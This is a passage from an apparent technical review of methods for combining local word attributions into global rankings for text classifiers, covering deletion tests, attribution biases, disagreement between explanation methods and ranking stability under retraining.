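| LIME's formula | the | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Average | Zanzibar | 0.0164 | 0.0015 |
| Entropy-weighted | refund | 0.0164 | 0.0050 |

With the same model, texts and scores, the average ties for first place on one measure and comes last on the other, while LIME's formula does the reverse. Under these assumptions, deleting a word from all $N$ texts lowers the average prediction by the sum of the word's scores, divided by $N$. The best word to delete first is therefore the one with the largest sum, which LIME's formula ranks first.

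This probably explains much of why LIME's formula did so well with Anchors despite listing "it", "the" and "to", though the studies also used different local explanations and models, which may have contributed. The first measure is better for someone who wants an order that works within any given text, and the second for someone who will read only 20 words and wants those with the largest total effect on the dataset.

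The baseline in the later study ignores the explanations and ranks a word by the share of texts containing it that belong to the class. A word that occurs in only one text gets the top score of 1 if that text belongs to the class, so the baseline has the same weakness as the average. Beating it therefore doesn't show that Anchors adds much to a sensible count of which words go with which class.

### The cost of speed

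Testing every word in every text is slow. Mor and colleagues cut the running time by a factor of up to 30, from hours to minutes, mostly by accepting less certainty about individual words.

Their program keeps a running list of the top words and updates it after each text, so a user can stop early. It skips a word that couldn't make the list even with a perfect record in the remaining texts, which cuts the running time by 30–40%. When it replaces words in a text, it considers 50 candidates for each gap instead of 500. It also lowers the threshold for words that have often been anchors, and it allows a larger chance of error in each test.

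The shortcut of using 50 candidates consistently improved the deletion scores, and allowing more errors per test usually did too. A ranking combines thousands of tests, so errors in individual tests matter less and the settings can be looser than for a single explanation. Lowering the threshold for previously successful words did the most harm. It makes later tests easier for those words to pass, so a word that passed by mistake can become more likely to pass again.

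The evidence on the combined shortcuts is mixed. In one set of comparisons, they generally preserved the quality of the ranking but reduced it for the positive coronavirus tweets. In another, they lowered the deletion scores in every case but one. The fast and slow versions shared around 80% of their top words, or about 16 out of 20, though the overlap was sometimes smaller for BERT. The shortcuts are reasonable for a first look at a classifier, but an auditor who needs to know whether a particular word is on the list should run the slow version.

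### One ranking or several

All these formulas produce one list for a whole dataset or class, which hides the fact that a word can matter in one kind of text and not in another. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds separate rankings for different kinds of utterance. Its classifier, based on the small language model DistilGPT2, predicts whether a customer in a service chat is a person or a chatbot.

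They first labelled parts of each utterance with dialogue acts, which describe what the speaker is doing, such as stating the number of travellers or a preferred area for a hotel. They then combined the attribution scores separately for each act. To explain a new utterance, their system takes the top words and phrases for the acts in that utterance and adds up their scores. In one example where the customer states travel needs, questions such as "any options?" pointed to a chatbot, while personal details such as "my wife" pointed to a human.

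Yuan and colleagues compared rankings by dialogue act with global rankings on conversations about hotels and travel, using the deletion measure from the Anchors study. They combined scores with either the probabilistic formula or a statistic that compares word frequencies between two groups of texts. With lists of up to 20 entries, the rankings by dialogue act did better for every combination of dataset, class and formula, and the differences were statistically significant.

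Part of this gain comes from how the test works. A list chosen to fit an utterance will contain more words that occur in it, so the test deletes more of the text. The researchers attribute the lower scores on human utterances, whose wording varies more, to low overlap. Deleting equal numbers of words from each utterance would show whether the rankings by dialogue act also identify more influential words.

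Dialogue acts suit customer service, but other collections need different groupings. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds groups automatically by clustering examples with similar local explanations, and recomputes the explanations within each group so that outside data don't affect them. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps a few of the local models instead of averaging them. On tabular data, as few as five could approximate the original model about as well as a full set of 500.

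Smaller groups also contain fewer occurrences of each word, which makes the word's average score noisier. An analyst of product reviews could start by splitting them by product type and checking whether the top words differ enough to justify separate lists.

### What deletion tests leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues' doubt about deletion tests also applies to global rankings. A prediction may fall only because the altered text differs from the text the model was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this by removing the top-ranked features from both the training and test data and training a new model. The altered inputs then resemble the training data, but the test evaluates the new model rather than the one the analyst set out to explain.

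Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, the deletion clearly caused the drop, because nothing else changed. But training never taught the model how to respond to such an input, so its response depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. In their example, BERT learns the sentiment of single words, and each test replaces the word with the mask token. The test therefore compares BERT's prediction for the word with its output for the mask token alone, which the training data contained no information about.

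Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts, with most of the words removed at random, to the training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. An auditor who has to judge an existing model can't use this remedy, because the developer has to apply it before releasing the model.

Comparing each ranking with random deletions of the same size is easier. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the highest-scoring 20% of the tokens in a text, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They compared the result with 50 random selections of equal size. Across seven language models, four English tasks and two attribution methods, the explanations did worse than random selections in 18 of 56 cases. The result also depended on how they removed the other tokens.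 For one model and task, the explanation beat 86% of random selections when they deleted those tokens but only 43% when they replaced them.

Matching the number of deletions would be especially useful for the measure in the Anchors study. A list that includes "the", "it" and "to" removes far more words from the texts than a list of rare words, so general damage to the texts raises its score more. Deleting random words that are equally common would show how much of the drop comes from the particular words on the list.

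Redundancy causes a separate problem, which would remain even if the model handled incomplete texts perfectly. Suppose either "terrible" or "awful" is enough for a negative prediction, and a review contains both. Deleting one changes nothing, so the test makes each look unimportant. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give a small example with four input features that are all present:

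$$f(x) = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$$

The output starts at 1, and removing any one feature first doesn't change it. The best order removes $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ in turn, and the total drop after each removal is 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1. The highest score an explanation can get is the average of these drops, 0.6. If the formula has "and" in place of "or", the highest possible score rises to 0.925.

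A perfect explanation can get different scores on different models, even additive ones. If four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting them in that order gives a score of 0.75. If they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the score is 0.90. In real networks, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score on the same dataset averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and text, which requires a search over possible orders of deletion. Without rescaling, an analyst can compare formulas on the same model and texts, but a higher score for one model doesn't show that its ranking is more faithful than another model's.

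Redundant words are common where a ranking would be most useful. "Posting" and "Host" appear together in newsgroup headers, so a classifier that has learned both may perform almost as well when only one is missing. Deleting several words at once helps if the whole redundant group is near the top of the list. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) recomputes the scores after each round of deletion and retraining. A faithful method should mark "Host" as important once "Posting" is gone. For a global ranking, this requires explaining the whole dataset again in every round.

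Deletion also tests only one meaning of importance. Suppose a review contains "terrible", "awful" and "never", and the probability of a negative prediction is 0.9. Deleting "terrible" leaves it at 0.9 because "awful" remains, while deleting "never" lowers it to 0.8. But keeping only "terrible" gives 0.8, and keeping only "never" gives 0.6. The deletion test therefore ranks "never" higher, while a test that keeps only one word ranks "terrible" higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and argues that the purpose of the explanation should justify the choice between them.

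The Anchors study mixes the two meanings. Anchors are words that are enough to keep a prediction the same, but the deletion measure tests whether the prediction changes when they are removed. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", each could be an anchor, yet deleting either one would have no effect. An auditor who wants to know whether removing a person's name would change a decision needs the deletion test. A developer who wants to find words that can trigger a spam label by themselves would learn more from adding candidate words to ordinary reviews.

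## Biases in local scores that averaging does not remove

Deletion tests compare ways of combining local scores, but every aggregation formula uses those scores as they are. If an explanation method overrates a word each time it occurs, the average over ten thousand occurrences will be stable but still too high. Experiments on BERT have found such biases toward particular words and positions in a text. Comparing several explanation methods reveals only some of these biases.

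### Noise shrinks and bias stays

Suppose the score of a word's $k$-th occurrence is

$$s_k = \theta + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\theta$ is the word's true effect under some chosen definition of importance, $b$ is a bias that is the same every time, and $\varepsilon_k$ is independent noise with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ scores then has an expected squared error of

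$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar{s}-\theta)^2\bigr] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More occurrences reduce only the second term.

For example, let "dull" have a true effect of 0.15 and no bias, let "film" have a true effect of 0.10 and a bias of 0.08, and let the noise be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. "Film" then wrongly ranks above "dull" about 59% of the time with 10 occurrences of each word, and about 99% of the time with 1,000. An analyst who repeated the work on fresh texts would get the same wrong order and might take that as confirmation.

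Biases in local scores distort a ranking by average signed score when they differ between words. A bias that is equal for all words shifts every average by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. A bias toward certain positions can become a bias toward certain words, because many words have a usual position in a text. If "overall" mostly appears near the end of reviews, a method that overrates late positions will overrate "overall".

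The mean absolute score can also turn noise into bias. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that the absolute values of SHAP estimates follow a folded normal distribution, so negative errors no longer cancel positive ones. If "the" has no effect and its scores are noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its mean absolute score settles at about 0.24, higher than that of a word that always scores 0.2. When the noise comes from SHAP's random sampling, an analyst can reduce it by averaging repeated runs on the same text before taking absolute values. Averaging nine runs per text would lower the score of "the" to about 0.08.

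Other biases follow from a method's definition. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves that Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature whose value equals the baseline, even if that feature matters most to the prediction. This happens because the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is the average of all embeddings, words with embeddings close to that average tend to get low scores in every text. These low scores are an error only if the analyst wanted something other than a comparison with that baseline.

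### Preferences for words and positions

To look for such preferences, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Because there was nothing to learn, the models performed at chance level. One dataset contained only "table", "the" and full stops, another only full stops and commas, and the third a set of different punctuation marks, each appearing once per text.

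The models were BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger relative that encodes positions differently. The researchers trained each model ten times per dataset, applied six explanation methods to 1,000 test texts, and recorded the highest-scoring token in each text. Without any bias, the top scores should be spread evenly across the 20 positions and the different tokens.

They measured the departure from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

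$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}}\,,\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+U_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of top tokens at position $i$, and $U_i$ is the share under an even spread. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A method that chose the first position half the time and otherwise chose at random would score about 0.47. The same formula works for words if $i$ stands for a token instead of a position.

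The table averages the distances over the three datasets. The plain gradient scores a piece by how strongly the output responds to small changes in its embedding. The researchers tested this method and Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input embedding, a step that Integrated Gradients normally includes.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
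|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient is the most biased method in every column. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, its position score reached 0.66 because it so often selected the start of the text. On the punctuation dataset, the same method and model scored only 0.05, so an analyst can't measure a method's bias once and subtract it everywhere.

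ModernBERT had the weaker position preference in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had the weaker word preference in 15. Kamp et al. call this a trade-off, but two models are too few to show that reducing one preference increases the other.

Some of these preferences may come from the models rather than the explanation methods. If a network trained on random labels responds more to the start of a text, an explanation that highlights the start is correct. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the distance from an even spread mixes the two sources, but they argue that the methods must contribute because different methods show different preferences on the same model. The experiment recorded only which token ranked first, so it can't show how large $b$ is for any word.

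Deletion tests did not reveal the problem. On the punctuation dataset, removing either the top token or all the other tokens barely changed the predictions, whichever method chose the top token. The plain gradient therefore looked no worse than the other methods.

The second experiment used real sentences about subjects such as climate change and traffic. Each text joined three sentences that stated a causal relation, or three that did not, and the researchers included all six orders of each trio. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly. Each sentence appears equally often in each position, so even if one sentence dominates the prediction, the top tokens should be spread evenly across the three positions. For BERT, they fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread ranged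 from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for SHAP. Most distances in the artificial data were much larger, which suggests that positional preferences matter less when a text contains strong evidence.

Kamp and his co-authors also measured how much each method's choices differed from those of the other five. In the artificial data, the method that differed most also had the strongest position preference in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest word preference in four of the six. The same was true of both models on the causal texts. The researchers cautiously suggest that an explanation that differs strongly from the others is more likely to be unreliable.

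This evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts, because eight of the ten matches in the artificial data come from the plain gradient. Some of the same results also point the other way, because a method without a position preference looks like an outlier when most methods share one. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, LIME had the weakest position preference of all six methods but differed from the others more than any method except the plain gradient. With BERT on the same data, the same was true of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication.

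### Comparing explanations with random choices

Random choices provide a comparison that doesn't depend on other explanation methods. The test by Basu and Chakraborty, which keeps the top 20% of tokens and deletes or replaces the rest, measures the share of the prediction that survives:

$$R = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of the 50 equally large random sets that have a lower $R$.

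In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so $R$ is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them gives a probability of 0.61, an $R$ of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

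The win rate measures how often the explanation beats a random choice, not by how much. A win rate of 92% therefore doesn't mean that the explanation preserved 92% of the prediction or identified 92% of the important words. A random choice would itself win about 50% of the time, or a little less in very short texts, because ties count as losses. If a text has five different tokens and the test keeps one, a fifth of the random sets match the explanation's choice exactly, so a random choice would win only about 40% of the time.

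Replacing tokens with ones from other texts avoids the unnatural fragments that deletion leaves, but it can bring in new evidence. Basu and Chakraborty excluded words that strongly indicate a class from the replacements, though some remained. In 5 of 28 comparisons using attention weights, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence, so a high rate under both interventions is better evidence than a higher rate under only one. Deletion gave higher rates in most comparisons on short texts, but replacement did for most models on long film reviews. For Llama 3.2, the rate on these reviews was 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement.

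Some of the failures look like the word and position preferences in the artificial data. When Llama 3.1 classified snippets of film reviews, the gradient method ranked "a" highest in "gorgeous, witty, seductive" and in "tender, heartfelt drama". The win rate was 0% under both interventions. The gradient explanations that did worse than random tended to favour function words at the start of a sentence. Averaging over many such texts would raise "a" in a global ranking.

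For BERT, Basu and Chakraborty report the share of texts in which the explanation did significantly better than random. On single sentences from film reviews, the share was 11% for LIME and zero for Integrated Gradients. On full reviews, it was 57% for the gradient and zero for both LIME and Integrated Gradients. On three other datasets, it was zero for every method.

The zeros are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. With 100 random sets per text for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. The correction for testing 500 texts then finds either at least 50 significant texts or none. A method could beat all 100 random sets in 40 texts and still have zero significant texts.

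### Does heavy splitting make explanations less faithful?

Basu and Chakraborty tested models on sentiment data in six languages other than English and found no simple relation between how many pieces a tokenizer cuts words into and how reliable the explanations are, although spreading a word's score over many pieces might make an explanation less reliable. The table gives win rates for attention weights under deletion, and the other columns show how many tokens each tokenizer uses per character, compared with English.

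| Language | GPT-2 tokens | GPT-2 win rate | Llama 3.1 tokens | Llama 3.1 win rate | Mistral tokens | Mistral win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.8× | 15.8% | 1.3× | 80.8% | 1.4× | 53.5% |
| German | 2.0× | 49.1% | 1.4× | 39.1% | 1.5× | 65.6% |
| Hindi | 8.1× | 65.4% | 2.5× | 44.6% | 5.0× | 53.1% |
| Chinese | 10.7× | 57.5% | 4.2× | 49.1% | 5.7× | 60.2% |

GPT-2 splits Hindi words far more than French words but has a much higher win rate in Hindi. The gradient method gives almost the same contrast, with 66% for Hindi and 15% for French. So the amount of splitting doesn't by itself predict faithfulness.

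The French figure is uncertain, however. Another table in the same paper gives 49% for GPT-2 in French with the same share of tokens kept, and French translations of English film reviews gave 38%. The datasets also differ between languages, so differences in win rates may come from the texts. Basu and Chakraborty regard tokenization as one factor among several.

The ratios also measure tokens per character, not pieces per word. If an English token averages four characters, GPT-2 uses about two tokens for each Hindi character. The top 20% of tokens are then parts of letters, so their win rate can't show whether scores merged into whole words would be faithful.

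There is evidence that splitting words into pieces matters within a language. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) compares models trained on many languages with models trained on one. The multilingual XLM-R splits English words into 1.32 pieces on average, against 1.13 for RoBERTa. Explanations of XLM-R mostly did worse on deletion tests than those of the single-language RoBERTa models.

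Across three languages and two model families, the multilingual model did worse when the difference in pieces per word was larger (correlation −0.91). But this is based on six points that form two clusters, one for each family. The families also differ in size and training data, which could explain much of the correlation.

Their tokenizer swap is better evidence. They replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with that of a French RoBERTa, adapted the embeddings to match, kept the other parameters, and then trained the model on the French tasks. They then removed the highest-scoring tokens and divided the effect on the prediction by the effect of removing random tokens. For Integrated Gradients, this ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.44, compared with 1.67 for the French RoBERTa. For attention weights, it rose from 1.09 to 1.39.

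Even so, the improvement may partly reflect how the test works. When Zhao and Aletras weakened every token in proportion to its score instead of removing a fixed share, the difference disappeared. Removing the top 10% of pieces often deletes only part of a word. Multilingual BERT splits the Spanish "defectos" ("defects") into "def", "##ecto" and "##s", and the model may still recognise the word after losing one of them. Merging the scores first and deleting whole words would show whether the explanations themselves are worse.

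### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods often pick different words. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared LIME, SHAP and the models' own importance measures, such as attention weights for BERT. They used Yelp reviews, sentences from film reviews, and a mixture of genuine and fake hotel reviews. They measured overlap as the number of words two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. Two top-ten lists with five words in common overlap by 5/15, or 0.33.

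LIME and SHAP did not consistently resemble each other more than either resembled the built-in measures. Researchers had expected them to, because both explain a prediction as a sum. The methods agreed no better on the most important word than on longer lists, and they generally agreed less on longer texts. For BERT on the hotel reviews, their lists did not overlap much more than random lists would.

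Later work found that related methods agree much more than unrelated ones. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For DistilBERT on five datasets, $\tau$ was between 0.39 and 0.55 for Integrated Gradients compared with a version of SHAP derived from it. It was between 0.003 and 0.15 for LIME compared with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

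A $\tau$ of 0.5 means that two rankings order 75% of token pairs the same way, while 0.1 means 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because $\tau$ covers every token and the order of unimportant tokens is mostly noise. An analyst who checks Integrated Gradients against a version of SHAP derived from it is largely repeating the same calculation.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that researchers often leave unstated, such as what counts as an absent word and which altered texts count as similar. For the word "not" in "This movie is not bad", LIME gave a score of 0.5 and SHAP gave 0.35, and both calculations were correct. If two methods use the same definitions and still disagree, at least one has an error, perhaps from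 taking too few samples.

### What agreement can establish

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) argues for using agreement between explanation methods as a cautious indicator of faithfulness. If methods that work in different ways give similar results, they are more likely to be right, as when independent experiments reproduce a finding. The paper acknowledges that most or even all of the methods could still be unfaithful.

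The argument depends on the methods making different errors. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, show why in work on image classifiers. If $E_j$ is the explanation from method $j$, $\bar{E}$ the average of all $J$ explanations and $\hat{E}$ the true one, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j-\hat{E}\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{E}-\hat{E}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j-\bar{E}\rVert^2$$

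The average squared error of the individual methods equals the squared error of their average score plus the variance between their scores. Averaging the methods removes only the variance, which does not indicate how large the remaining error is. For instance, if a word's true effect is 0.1 and three methods score it 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their average squared error is about 0.097. Variance accounts for only about 0.007 of that, and the average score of 0.4 is still 0.3 too high.

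Averaging can still help. In Rieger and Hansen's tests on five image networks, the combined explanations did at least as well as each individual method. But the formula guarantees only that the average is no worse than the typical method, so adding several poor methods to a good one can make the result worse.

Agreement between unrelated methods is evidence against errors specific to one of them, such as the plain gradient's tendency to give higher scores to words at the start of a text. But it can't rule out a bias the methods share. For example, two methods that both mask words may both be affected by the model's odd behaviour on masked text.

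Measuring the effects directly avoids this problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the measured effects of changing a network's internal features, and most of the associations did not survive correction for multiple testing. This result doesn't carry over directly from internal features to words.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created test cases for BERT in which the most important tokens are known. They inserted special tokens into copies of training texts and set the labels according to a single token in one version and the order of two tokens in another. BERT then correctly classified at least 99.7% of the test texts containing such tokens, while models trained without them classified only 50% correctly. The trained model must therefore rely on the inserted tokens,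 and a faithful explanation method should rank them first.

Some popular methods did poorly even on these simple cues, while one that other researchers had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. The choice of baseline and other details also affected the results. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on certain names could insert invented names in the same way and choose the method that finds them most reliably. The result would apply mainly to similar cues, since a method that finds a single decisive token may still miss a weak cue spread over many ordinary words.

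## How much a ranking changes with new data or a retrained model

A ranking can be wrong by chance as well as through bias, which averaging never removes. When Rönnqvist and colleagues trained the same web page classifier 100 times, most words that scored highly in any run did so in only a few runs. Whether this variation matters depends on whether the ranking should describe one trained model or the models that a training procedure tends to produce.

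### One model or many

An auditor of a deployed spam filter needs to know what that particular model relies on. The model's parameters are fixed, so the auditor can measure the ranking's uncertainty by explaining new samples of texts. A linguist who trains classifiers to study web genres cares more about what models trained for this task tend to rely on, so the linguist has to train several. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes explaining a fixed model from explaining a "learner", the procedure that produces models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, call the two goals model-level and population-level explanation.

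Let $\mu$ be a word's average score over all texts and all models that the procedure could produce. Each model's own average differs from $\mu$, with variance $\tau^2$ between models, and the scores in single texts vary around the model's average with variance $\sigma^2$. If an analyst trains $M$ models and explains $n$ fresh texts with each, the expected squared error of the overall average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}$$

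With one model, more texts reduce only the second term. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, 10,000 texts are enough to estimate the model's own average to within about 0.003, but that average is typically 0.05 away from $\mu$. Training 25 models and averaging their results reduces this distance to about 0.01.

Caraker and colleagues tried to separate the effects of new data and retraining on a medical dataset with 30 features. They trained 50 tree-based models and called a pair of features unstable if its order changed more than 10% of the time. They found that 37% of pairs were unstable when each model had its own split into training and test data, compared with 23% when all the models shared one split and differed only in the random seed. They attribute the difference to the changing test data, but the training data also changed in the first set-up, so differences between the models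 may explain part of it.

The check on neural networks better separates the effect of retraining from the effect of SHAP's background samples. Retraining a network 20 times made 87% of the pairs unstable, while recomputing SHAP 20 times for a single network, with different background samples, made only 11% unstable.

### Training one classifier 100 times

Rönnqvist and colleagues published the most thorough experiment on text in 2021 and extended it in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022). They call their method Stable Attribution Class Explanation (SACX). The experiment uses 38,760 English web pages in eight overlapping classes: narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken.

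Each run randomly splits the pages again, using 67% for training and the rest for validation. The researchers add a new output layer with random weights to the pretrained XLM-R model and train both. The model then classifies the validation pages. For each predicted class, the researchers use Integrated Gradients to score the pieces of each page and merge the scores by taking the maximum.

The next step keeps the 20 highest-scoring words on each page, and only for classes that the model predicted correctly. A word's global score for a class is the average of its remaining scores. After 100 runs, a filter removes words selected in too few of them; the threshold was 60% in 2021 and 70% in 2022. The method also drops very rare words.

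In the 2021 experiment, the classifiers had a mean F1 score of 65.1%. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds. On average, 82 of the top 100 keywords for a class appeared on no other class's list. "How", "recipe" and "tips" ranked near the top for how-to pages, and "question", "faq" and "forum" for discussions.

The Spoken class had no stable keyword in either experiment. Its F1 score averaged 26% in 2021, with a standard deviation of 27 points. If every run had either failed completely or reached the same score, these figures would mean that about half found no Spoken pages. A failed run can't produce any keywords, so no word could then reach 60%. The list may therefore be empty because the classifier often missed the class, not because the successful models disagreed about its vocabulary.

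Mean F1 rose to 68.4% in the 2022 paper, which also shows what the filter removes. Without the filter, the top ten words for informational description include "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald", with average scores between 0.79 and 0.93. The method selected each of the ten in only one or three runs. It selected "abstract" in 98 runs, but that word ranked 45th, with a score of 0.56. To collect 100 stable keywords for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

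They present this as a measure of how unstable the attributions are, but it also reflects how averaging tends to favour words with a single high score, such as "Zanzibar" in the earlier example.

The filter also tends to exclude words just because they are rare. If a word occurs on only two pages of a class, at least one of them will be in the validation set in about 55% of runs, so the word will usually fail a 60% filter even if every model relies on it heavily. But rarity can't explain why the method selected "lollies" only once, because even a word on a single page would be in the validation set in about 33 runs out of 100.

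Stable keywords can still reflect quirks of the corpus, because all 100 runs draw on the same pages. The 2022 list for opinion includes "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday", each selected in at least 97 runs. These may come from the date lines of blog posts. A developer would want to know about them, but they are little help in understanding how people express opinions.

### Evaluating the keyword lists

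The 2022 paper also proposes three measures of a keyword list. The first is the share of a class's keywords that are on no other class's list. The second, coverage, is the average share of a class's keywords that occur in one of its texts. The third compares coverage inside and outside the class:

$$\text{Dist}_{\text{ext}} = \frac{\text{Cov} - \text{XCov}}{\text{Cov}}$$

where $\text{XCov}$ is the average share of the keywords that occur in a text from outside the class. A value of 0 means that the keywords are equally common inside and outside, and 1 means that they never occur outside.

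Rönnqvist and colleagues compared SACX with two older methods. One is a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier with one coefficient per word. They also trained it 100 times. The other, TF-IDF, uses no classifier and picks words that are frequent in a class but occur in relatively few texts overall.

| Method | Keywords unique to the class | Coverage | Coverage inside against outside |
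|---|---|---|---|
| SACX | 82.6% | 10.1% | 44.3% |
| SVM | 91.4% | 10.5% | 39.9% |
| TF-IDF | 29.9% | 10.4% | 43.9% |

A typical text contains about 10 of the 100 SACX keywords for its own class and between 5 and 6 of those for a class it doesn't belong to. The researchers chose the method's settings partly based on these measures. Other settings raised the last figure to 59% but severely reduced coverage.

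The measures show how well the words separate the classes, which is useful to a linguist, but not whether XLM-R relies on those words. TF-IDF doesn't use XLM-R and does almost as well on two of the three measures.

The paper also treats SACX's smaller share of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, as an advantage. They make up 12% of its keywords, against 16% for the other methods. Preferring fewer function words is reasonable in keyword analysis, but as a way to judge explanations of the classifier, it assumes from the start that the classifier makes little use of them. A model may well rely on "to" to recognise instructions.

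The SVM keywords were more stable, with an average selection frequency of 92% against 74% for SACX. But the SVM method selected the 1,000 highest coefficients per class in each run, while SACX selected 20 words per page, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

### Changing only the random seed

SACX changes the training pages, the validation pages and the starting weights together, so it can't show which of them makes a word unstable. Other experiments hold the data fixed. An early one, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), compared attention and gradient explanations from text classifiers that differed only in their seeds.

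Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. The random seed set the output layer's starting weights, the order of the training texts, and which neurons dropout switched off. They chose 100 models whose accuracies, from 95.0% to 95.7%, did not differ significantly, and used LRP to explain the models' classifications of two short texts that all of the models classified alike.

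For this group of models, the correlation between explanations was 0.13 on one text and 0.38 on the other. It would be near 1 if the models relied on the same words. In a news item, the explanations for two of the models gave the most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation for a third gave the most weight to "partis" ("parties"), "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne". Someone who saw only one of these explanations could conclude that the classifier relies on style or on subject, depending on which one they saw.

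Bogaert and colleagues contrast this with a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, which is only 88.9% accurate but gives the same explanation when retrained on the same data. Its training has a single solution, so the seed has no effect. New training articles would still change its coefficients.

The correlations come from only two texts, and they don't show how much a global ranking would change. Averaging over many texts cancels the effect of a seed that raises a word's score in some texts and lowers it in others, but not the effect of one that raises the score in every text. Measuring $\tau$ for a global ranking requires averaging each model's scores over the same large collection and then comparing the averages.

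*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) examines what makes explanations more or less stable. In its simplest task, models had to tell whether each of 10,000 ten-word sentences contained "John" or "James". Explanations from 100 models were almost identical, and shuffling the words of every sentence made them only slightly less similar.

The next task kept "John" in one class and replaced it with a random word in the other. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but explanations for the second class became much less stable, and their correlation with the average explanation fell to around 0.7. That class is recognisable only by the absence of "John", and an explanation can score only words that are present.

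That figure can't be compared directly with a correlation between two explanations, because correlating an explanation with the average of many others gives a higher number. If each explanation is a shared part plus independent variation, and two of them have a correlation of $r$, then each has a correlation of about $\sqrt{r}$ with the average. A value of 0.7 therefore corresponds to about 0.5 between two models, and Bogaert's 0.13 and 0.38 correspond to about 0.36 and 0.62 when measured against the average, as in Loncour.

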